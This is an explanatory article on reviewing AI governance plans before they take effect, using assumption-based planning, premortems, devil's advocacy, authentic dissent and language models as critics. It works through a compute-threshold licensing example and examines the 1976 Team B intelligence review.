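# Expert review and red-teaming of AI governance plans before they are carried out

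## What reviewing a plan before it is carried out involves

In an expert review of an AI governance plan, qualified people criticize the draft before anyone acts on it. The plan may be a national strategy, a bill, a code of practice or a company's safety policy. The reviewers may write comments, play the part of the people the plan would restrain, or ask what would have to be true for the plan to work. Armies and government science agencies used most of these methods long before anyone drafted a plan for AI.

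A strategic plan is a document that sets out what an actor should do over years to reach a goal, and why those steps should work. Bills, codes and company safety policies also count, since each rests on a claim that its rules will lead to a particular result.

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, often by playing its opponents. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) separates two jobs that people often confuse. In its terms, a red team challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions, while a "red cell" takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or other key party to work out how that party would react. For an AI bill, an economist who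 rechecks the cost estimate does the red team's job, and a lawyer who looks for loopholes as a company would does the red cell's.

Peer review is written assessment of a draft by qualified people who did not write it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, required it for important government science in a bulletin in the Federal Register (2005). An agency chooses its peer reviewers for their expertise, and OMB distinguished this from public comment, which is open to anyone. It pointed out that the people who know most about a subject may never submit a comment.

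In AI, "red-teaming" now usually means testing a model. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, describe four steps common to most such tests of generative AI: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can fix the faults. The system already exists, and the testers can try it as often as they like. People who red-team a plan have to challenge claims about the future, for example that companies will comply, or that inspectors will notice when they don't. Majumdar and colleagues regard the word's narrower meaning as a loss, because red teams originally challenged assumptions before a project was approved. Their complaint is about how firms build AI systems, but it applies with more force to a law, which nobody can test in a laboratory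 first.

### Why AI plans need review in advance

Many of these plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Regulators are interested in compute because it comes from physical chips in large buildings, which are easier to track than ideas. Some plans look further ahead to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many drafters also worry about a race. A firm that stops for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and American and Chinese officials who think of slowing their own firms have to ask whether the other country's firms would slow down too.

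People who draft a plan to prevent AI catastrophes may not learn for years whether they made a mistake, whereas a city that changes its bus timetable finds out within weeks. Even under a bad plan, a year may well pass without a catastrophe, and the first evidence of a mistake may be the disaster the plan was meant to prevent.

Opponents also adapt to a plan. Unlike an earthquake, which does not respond to a building code, companies and foreign governments will have the plan's text and will change their behavior in response.

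Plans are also slow to fix. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have had a state agency begin updating the definition of a "covered model" in 2027, nearly three years after the bill's introduction. Treaties take even longer to change because an amendment normally needs the consent of the other parties. A company can change its own policy faster, but the policy can still become outdated first. In October 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its approach to frontier risk and gave part of the research to its Superalignment team; by May 2024 that team no longer existed. Both cases appear in *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which compares five US proposals and was written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

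Review takes time, which is why OMB exempted urgent health and safety findings from it. Reviewers are often better placed than drafters to notice what the drafters took for granted, though they can't predict the future any better.

### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

A load-bearing assumption is a belief that would make the plan fail if it were false. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, developed the best-known procedure for finding such beliefs while helping the US Army think about doctrine up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues called an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's plans. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

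It can be hard to tell which assumptions a plan depends on. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and it spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the plan did not depend on that assumption. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, though nobody had written that down. If that assumption was wrong, the whole concept was in trouble.

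The procedure has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan, stated and unstated.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could overturn them.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption to be weakening or broken.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

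Dewar uses the example of a dinner date on Friday to explain the difference between shaping and hedging. If your car has been unreliable, taking it to the repair shop is shaping, while asking your neighbour today whether you could borrow hers on Friday is hedging.

Most of the difficulty lies in the plan's unstated assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for sentences that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" reflects a belief about the world, because an army could sensibly choose otherwise. A promise to produce the best soldiers reveals little, because no army would aim to produce the worst. By the same test, a reviewer of an AI plan can learn a lot from a promise to license training runs but almost nothing from a promise to "promote safe innovation". The UK Ministry of Defence also suggests marking words like "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown".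 For each assumption, the reviewer then asks what evidence supports it, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what happens to the plan if it is wrong.

Interviews, speeches and testimony can also help reveal a plan's assumptions. Dewar also recommends showing outsiders the list and telling them that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because newcomers often add one that seemed too obvious to mention. Other methods include the premortem, in which people hear that the plan has failed and must explain why, and scenario scrutiny, in which they write a detailed story of the plan working and see where it breaks down. In the Army case, the analysts and the doctrine's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues thought that only the implicit ones among their printed examples were arguably important, which gives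 reviewers good reason to look beyond the assumptions that planners list.

The evidence that the procedure improves plans is thin. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method's worth, and relied instead on whether planners found it useful. The later evidence from Dewar, who developed the method, is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, for instance, his team noticed that a manufacturing company's plans assumed a booming economy. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The story makes it plausible that outsiders can spot what planners miss, but it doesn't show that the company benefited.

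Narayanan and colleagues designed their questions for AI governance in particular. They first break a proposal into four parts: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. A goal without means, they observe, is only an aspiration, and means without a goal have no clear purpose. They then derive the assumptions by asking how the parts fit together:

- Which risks are important to mitigate, and who should have primary oversight of frontier AI?
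- Do the people who receive tasks exist, and can they carry them out?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's objectives?

Four of the five proposals depended on government having enough technical talent, and four depended on outside auditors with the capacity and access to inspect AI systems. The CSET researchers doubted that either condition was secure, citing a shortage of technical workers in the United States and auditors who lack independence. A legislator could therefore pay for government expertise, for example, before deciding which proposal she prefers. The four parts don't cover when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their steps. A reviewer should still ask about timing, because omitting it is a serious flaw in a plan that runs over many years.

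### A worked example: licensing large training runs

Suppose a country decides to license every training run above a compute threshold, say 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to stop anyone from training a model that could help to cause mass casualties. A developer must apply to a new licensing office before the run starts, and the office may refuse. Two of the five proposals in the CSET study also include licences for frontier AI.

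At least five assumptions hold this plan up.

| Assumption | What would show it to be false | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office can detect large runs | A powerful model appears that no licensed run accounts for | Make data centres report their largest customers | Protect and reward employees who report unlicensed runs |
| The threshold tracks danger | A model trained below the line does as well on tests of dangerous abilities as the licensed ones | Let the office change the number without a new law | Test models before release, whatever their compute |
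| Firms do not relocate | Domestic firms begin their largest runs in a country without licences | Agree on a common threshold with other countries | Apply safety rules to every model on sale at home, wherever the developer trained it |
| The office can hire experts | Senior technical posts stay empty for a year | Pay salaries close to those in industry | Sign contracts in advance with outside laboratories |
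| Ministers will back a refusal | Ministers overrule the office because a rival country is ahead | Fix the grounds for refusal in law | Prepare a restricted licence with strict security conditions |

Detection needs more care than the table suggests. Dewar and colleagues want unambiguous signposts that nobody can fake. A year without reports of unlicensed runs meets neither requirement, because it is equally consistent with perfect compliance and perfect evasion. The office needs evidence that evaders do not control, such as a comparison of chip sales with the computing power that data centres declare.

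Reviewers can test the threshold with arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text in the training data). A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the developer would need a licence. If the developer stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and no licence would be needed, but the model would probably be only a little weaker.

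Assumptions also depend on one another, as Narayanan and colleagues note in an appendix. An office without experts can't interpret the data centres' records, so if hiring fails, detection soon fails too. Repairs can also conflict. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models, but it would require more firms to hold a licence and give more of them a reason to leave. Of the five, relocation looks the most damaging, because the office would have little left to license if its largest applicants moved abroad. A hiring problem develops more slowly and can be fixed with money. This ranking is a judgement, which forecasters could test by putting a probability on each assumption.

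An outsider reading the table might add a sixth assumption, that somebody can predict from an application what the finished model will be able to do. The plan needs this because the developer applies before training, when the model does not exist yet. If nobody can make that prediction, the office will have almost no basis for granting or refusing licences, however well it detects training runs and however good its staff are.

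### Design choices in a review

Reviews of the same draft can differ in who the reviewers are, how independent they are, what they are allowed to see, at what stage they see the draft, whether anyone publishes their findings, and whether the author must respond.

The UK Ministry of Defence wants a team to combine subject experts with clever people who do not know the subject. It considers six members ideal, though it says there is no hard rule. OMB puts expertise first, then a range of scientific viewpoints. For the licensing plan, a sensible team might include someone who has run a data centre and someone who has investigated smuggling.

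In the narrow sense, a reviewer is independent if they took no part in writing the draft. A broader sense also covers their employment and financial ties. OMB worries little about scientists who win government grants in open competition and more about those with consulting contracts. Independent reviewers are harder to find for AI plans, since many of the people who understand frontier training best work for the companies that a plan would regulate. OMB accepts that agencies sometimes need an expert who has a conflict of interest, and asks them to consider disclosing the conflict. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners may resent outside reviewers, and that an unscrupulous client can use them for "hatchet jobs".

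Reviewers' findings depend on what they can access. OMB requires agencies to give reviewers the key studies, data and models for its most influential class of scientific assessments, which includes any with a potential impact above $500 million in a year. Many journals give reviewers less. Someone who reads only the public text of a company's safety policy can check its logic, but not whether the company ran the tests it promised.

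OMB also limits reviewers to assessing the science and leaves policy decisions, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable, to officials. The two are hard to separate in a strategic plan. For example, the right compute threshold depends on both what large models can do and how much risk the country will accept, and a reviewer can hardly discuss one without the other.

OMB wants review before an agency announces its options, while the agency is not yet committed and interest groups have not taken firm positions. Dewar and colleagues, by contrast, find their method more useful on mature plans, because planners whose plan is tentative or has no budget have not yet had to make the trade-offs that expose their assumptions. The useful time for review is between the two, when the draft is specific enough to criticize and the planners are still willing to change it.

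Publishing reviews lets outsiders see whether the author took the criticism seriously. OMB's compromise is to tell the public the reviewers' names but not necessarily who made which comment, so that reviewers can be frank. Another reason for some secrecy in the licensing case is that a published list of ways to hide a training run would help people who want to hide one.

An author's duty to respond to reviewers can be strong or weak. OMB treats a review as complete only once the agency has considered and addressed the comments, and the agency must publish its response for the most influential assessments. The agency may still reject the advice. The UK Ministry of Defence asks the sponsor of a red team to be ready to act on the findings. It also warns that if devil's advocates (people assigned to argue against a plan whatever they believe) are used only as a formality, planners may become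 more confident in a flawed plan because it seems to have passed a test.

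## Experiments on premortems, devil's advocates and real dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested several ways to get a group to criticize its own plan. Besides premortems and devil's advocates, they have studied authentic dissenters, who really think the plan is wrong, and dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debates the rest of the group.

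In most of the experiments, researchers counted the objections people raised, asked how confident they were in the plan, or had judges rate the group's decision. A government that commissions a review cares whether the plan works, but few experiments have measured that, because in most of them nobody carried out the plan.

### Premortems

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the usual procedure in a short article for managers:

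1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the list is complete.
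5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader tells the team that the project has failed and asks what went wrong, instead of asking what might go wrong as in an ordinary review. Klein thought that projects often fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. In a premortem, finding weaknesses is the task and no longer looks disloyal. For the plan to license large training runs, the leader might say that five years have passed and an unlicensed developer has just released the kind of model the law was supposed to prevent. One person might write that the office never hired anyone who could interpret a data centre's records, and another that the developer had split its training run between three countries.

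One of Klein's examples concerns software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't run easily on some laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. The story fits his explanation, but an ordinary round of criticism might have revealed the same problem.

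Klein's article also contains an often-repeated statistic. It says Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people were 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" if they imagined that the outcome had already happened. According to Collins in *The premortem*, the experiment actually found that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, and the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons. A group that would have listed ten objections to the licensing plan might therefore list thirteen, but the extra three could all be wrong or trivial.

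Premortems don't always produce more reasons why a plan might fail. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who ran a premortem gave no more reasons than those who imagined a worst case. In a later comparison, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who ran a premortem did give more reasons.

In 2010, Klein, Veinott and Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and running a premortem. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition. This rebound is hard to interpret, because the students may have fixed the plan or may just have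 felt better after writing down some fixes.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop with a much simpler plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university had given them five days to change their email passwords after a security breach. Some students then imagined that the plan had failed completely, others imagined complete success, and a control group did a filler task. Confidence fell most after the premortem, with a difference between groups of 0.81 standard deviations (d = 0.81), which researchers usually call large. In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence. That is mildly encouraging for a drafter who has to work alone, although 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

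Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A premortem could also scare drafters into abandoning a sound plan, and a reviewer can't tell from confidence ratings whether it corrected overconfidence or undermined a good plan.

Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came closer to testing whether the objections were right. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a fuse to a torpedo so that it could explode near its target as well as on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they proposed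 better changes to the plan.

The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also compare each team's list with serious risks that the project's planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these risks, which is better evidence than a count of objections because the risks occurred. But 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method. Brainstorming is also a weak baseline, since its usual rules discourage people from criticizing one another's ideas.

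A larger set of experiments suggests that premortems reduce overconfidence but also lead people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reported three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, which Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some explained an imagined failure, while others explained an imagined success, an outcome that could go either way, or nothing. The premortem reduced overconfidence especially compared with imagining success, but the groups did not differ in whether they then took action to improve their results.

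People who run a premortem on the licensing plan could make the same mistake, for example by blaming its failure on a hostile foreign government and never considering that they had set the threshold badly. The leader can counter this by asking what the drafters could have done about each reason on the list. Gandhi's participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the effect may be weaker in a team of outside reviewers, who have less reason to protect the drafters.

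### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Management researchers usually set up devil's advocacy by splitting a group into drafters and critics, rather than using the more familiar lone critic in a meeting. The drafters write down their recommendations, along with the assumptions and facts behind them. The critics attack whatever they think is wrong but do not offer a plan of their own. The drafters revise, and the exchange continues until both sides can accept the result.

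Dialectical inquiry requires more work from the critics, who reverse the drafters' assumptions and write a counter-plan that would make sense if the reversed assumptions were true. The two sides then debate until they agree on a set of assumptions, and base their final recommendations on them. A devil's advocate might object that firms will move abroad under the licensing plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics would assume that the firms have already moved and design a policy for that situation, perhaps one that applies safety rules to every model sold domestically. The drafters would then have to explain why licensing was still the better choice.

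In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with plain consensus, in which members discussed the problem until everyone could accept a solution. Groups that used either technique produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept the group's decision. Officials who take part in a review often have to carry out the plan, so a loss of goodwill could cancel some of the gain in quality.

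Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, argued that structured conflict helps groups make better use of their members' abilities. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced final recommendations and assumptions that were significantly better than the average of their members' individual ones. This is a modest standard, because a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. A government with one outstanding analyst might do as well by relying on that analyst alone.

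Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. The clearest result of Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis was that devil's advocacy did better than expert advice that nobody challenged. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. Valacich and Schwenk later concluded, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, that both techniques improved on unchallenged expert advice.

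The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. In many of the early experiments, people learned to predict a quantity from several unreliable cues, which is very different from drafting a strategy. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the findings from such tasks equivocal and suggested that the order in which people saw the material might have affected the results.

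*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports experiments with a longer-term task, a business game played by business undergraduates and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier findings. Long-term positioning is closer to the aim of an AI strategy than a one-off decision is, although a game compresses the long term into a few sessions.

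Dialectical inquiry takes more work than devil's advocacy, but it is probably worth it for a plan with many unstated assumptions, because critics have to work out what the plan depends on before they can write a counter-plan. Devil's advocacy suits a draft that already states its assumptions.

### Authentic dissent

A group can also include someone who already disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that this works better than assigning someone to disagree. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she described an experiment that isolated the effect of sincerity. Each participant considered a compensation claim and read three other people's arguments. Two agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some conditions the third, person B, argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was B's true opinion, while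 others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

The experimenters wrote B's arguments in advance and used the same ones in both conditions, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about B. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted each person's thoughts and noted whether they were the person's own or paraphrases of others. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their initial view. Someone who responds to an objection by collecting reasons to dismiss it may end up more attached to the plan than before. The UK Ministry of Defence saw this danger in using devil's advocates as a formality.

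*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the participants had reacted badly only because they didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. In one condition the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, in another it knew that the devil's advocate disagreed, and in a third it didn't know either way. This time the researchers also measured the quantity and quality of the group's solutions. Authentic dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate, including the one known to believe the argument.

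In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people think harder when they face someone who truly believes something different, and that they can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She added that a single challenger frees others to disagree with a majority, even if the challenger is wrong. A reviewer with a mistaken objection to the licensing plan could still be useful, because someone else might then voice a better one.

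These results are compatible with the findings in favour of devil's advocacy, because the studies made different comparisons. Schweiger and his co-authors compared assigned critics with groups that had no critics, while Nemeth compared them with people who sincerely disagreed. Together, the studies suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no critic but worse than a real opponent. Review organisers should therefore start by looking for qualified people who already think the plan is a mistake, such as an economist who has argued publicly against licensing.

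Nemeth's design may understate the advantage of sincere critics, since in real life they would probably also argue better than assigned ones. But the experiments left out some of their drawbacks. A sincere critic of an AI law may work for a company that the law would restrain, and drafters may find it easy to dismiss a critic whose views they already know. When everyone in the field shares an assumption, there may be no sincere critic of it, so a premortem or an assigned critic is still the best available option.

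### Language models as critics

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also play devil's advocate. This may help when junior officials hesitate to contradict a minister for fear of harming their careers. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an early test in which Chiang and colleagues had a model challenge the conclusions of groups predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under the right conditions their decisions improved.

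Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran a larger experiment with 414 people recruited online, who worked in groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two private facts about each. Each member's own information made a different candidate look best, so a group needed to pool its private facts to identify the best one.

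In two thirds of the groups, a language model, GPT-5, followed the chat and intervened when it rated doing so as likely to help. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, or argued for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It did not have the candidates' ratings. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the right decision. With it, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so when it wrote to members privately, and the same number did when it wrote to the whole group. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

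The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocacy, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. The scoring may also have made the model look more useful than it was. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of these groups, the model may have helped persuade the third member after the other two had found the answer. More agreement is good when a task has a known answer, but in the review of an AI plan it could mean that people have stopped objecting too early.

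Groups in government also have hierarchies, which make dissent riskier for some members than for others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, assigned 96 people to groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When a model regularly contributed counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere became more flexible and participants were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The juniors participated more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. An agency that wants to protect its junior staff should therefore be careful about passing their objections through a chatbot, even if it hides their names.

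Interviews in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) give some idea of how juniors experience a model that argues against the majority. One felt less isolated because someone else had a different opinion too. Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

For long policy documents, a model is more likely to write comments than to join a chat, and those comments may be too kind and too vague. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared model-written and human reviews of academic research. The models were more positive and concentrated on general qualities such as clarity and sound methods, while the human reviewers more often pointed to concrete problems. A review of the licensing bill in that style might request more detail on enforcement, and the drafters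 could satisfy the request by adding a paragraph without changing the bill's substance.

A more demanding prompt might help, such as the one in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which applies the premortem to a forecast. The model is told that the consensus turned out to be badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and each time it has to work backwards to the false assumption and the evidence that people ignored. Asking in both directions is a sensible change to Klein's procedure because it doesn't reward pessimism. A reviewer could also ask a model to explain why the licensing plan worked much better than expected. The answer might be that insurers refused to cover unlicensed developers, in which case the drafters might want to talk to insurers now.

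*PreFlect* (2026) presents a method in which an AI agent criticizes its own plan before acting, and warns that such criticism can become overly speculative if nothing grounds it. The method has the agent attempt each of many tasks three times, then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to extract common planning errors. The agent looks for these errors in new plans. A country cannot repeatedly pass the same licensing law to compare the outcomes, so a model that reviews such a law has to rely on looser comparisons with other laws.

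Researchers can also count how often a software agent's plans fail, which is rarely possible with human planners. In *SIMMER* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 planned 100 simulated tasks, with and without instructions to check in advance for particular kinds of failure. The checks cut failures by an average of 1.48 per plan (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97). They cut irreversible failures, which an AI governance plan most needs to avoid, by only 0.18 per plan, from an average of 0.55, and this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

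### From short tasks to plans that last decades

The human experiment that came closest to testing whether a plan works used 52 army cadets. They worked in teams through six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with the standard military method of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is evidence that premortems can improve what people do as well as how they feel about a plan. But the cadets found out within minutes whether their plan had worked, and no one was trying to get around it.

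Field reports on premortems cover longer projects than the experiments do, but they measure less. EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, looked at almost eight years of premortems and recommended them as a best practice. Teams had identified up to 60 risks in about half a day, far more efficiently than with other techniques. That professionals did this on real projects makes it more credible that experts can use the method, but the number of risks they identified doesn't show whether the projects went better as a result.

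Not all the laboratory participants were students. Gallop's engineers had relevant experience, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. The social findings probably apply to experts too. Officials and researchers are also reluctant to contradict a superior, and they may be more attached to a plan than students are, because they have spent months on it and their reputations depend on it. If so, the techniques have more to correct among experts than in the laboratory. But the same attachment could also make experts better at explaining criticism away.

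The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the group already had all the facts it needed and only had to share them. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts* notes that research on artificial devil's advocates has concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. For the licensing plan, some of the crucial facts don't exist yet, such as how much compute a dangerous model will need in ten years. A premortem can't supply those facts, though it can bring out what a participant knows but hasn't said, as it did with the laptops.

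The laboratory tasks also lacked opponents who adapt, as AI companies would to a licensing law. People running a premortem can imagine how a company would respond, but role-playing experiments, in which someone plays the opponent and makes its decisions, test such predictions more directly.

A single session also becomes outdated over a plan's lifetime. Collins advises teams to return to a premortem's results throughout a project, and Klein thinks the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble. For a plan lasting decades, the drafters could turn the most serious imagined failures into signposts, as in assumption-based planning, and run a new premortem whenever a signpost appears.

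Governments could produce better evidence themselves. A ministry that drafts dozens of regulations a year could choose half of them at random for a premortem, then compare how often it had to amend or withdraw the regulations in each half over the next five years. The results would come too late for any AI plan now in draft, but they would show how real rules drafted by experts fared after coming into force.

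## Team B and Millennium Challenge 2002: two red teams and their results

In laboratory studies, researchers decide who criticizes a plan and what counts as a good result, but in government the sponsor of the review usually decides, and may have a stake in the outcome. Two American red teams, Team B in 1976 and the red team in Millennium Challenge 2002, had expert members and official backing. Team B also had secret evidence, and the 2002 team took part in a $250 million exercise. People still argue about what each showed.

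### Team B

Every year the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It was the official judgement of the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, and it could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the estimates had understated Soviet progress. That August its chairman asked President Ford to let outsiders analyse the same evidence in competition with the agencies.

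William Colby, the director at the time, resisted. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he found it hard to imagine how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies, and he suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. A history published by the Wilson Center traces the debate between the agencies and their critics over the estimates back to 1960, and notes that Colby had already abolished the office that wrote them.

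The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave the fullest official account of Team B in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee studied the procedure and deliberately did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union. Team B consisted of three teams. According to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, one studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet policy and objectives.

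Members of the advisory board had asked for the review because they disagreed with the estimates, and they helped choose the teams. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the team on objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. The Senate committee later concluded that this team reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that its composition had predetermined the outcome.

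Pipes's team concluded that the Soviet Union intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was already doing so. It also accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. American planners relied on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other in return. The team argued that Soviet leaders rejected this doctrine and were building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, and that it therefore made no sense to measure those forces by American criteria.

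The committee did not publish the conclusions of the two technical teams, but it considered their part of the exercise the most rewarding. The teams had "mutual give-and-take" with the agencies' analysts and clearly made a constructive contribution. Analysts can use test data to debate a missile's accuracy, but the same missile is consistent with several intentions. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought that outsiders might usefully evaluate capabilities but that an "independent" analysis of objectives was impractical.

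The committee also criticized how both sides had behaved. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. Pipes's team spent much of its time criticizing far older estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. People whom the committee could not identify leaked details to the press, and in December 1976 an article claimed that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee called incorrect.

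Senator Gary Hart, who served on the committee, went further than his colleagues and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He also pointed out that the departments taking part could already object to an estimate, and often did. The Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

Team B's defenders had serious arguments too. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that it was reasonable to choose reviewers who disagreed with the estimates if the aim was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar review in 1962 would have needed sceptics of the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. His argument fits the experiments in which sincere dissenters made people think harder than assigned ones did.

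Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate. He said the agencies had wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much, and then that it would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Team B's defenders still make this case. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) also criticises the agencies for their rivalry and for habitually looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and considers some of these faults still common in American assessments.

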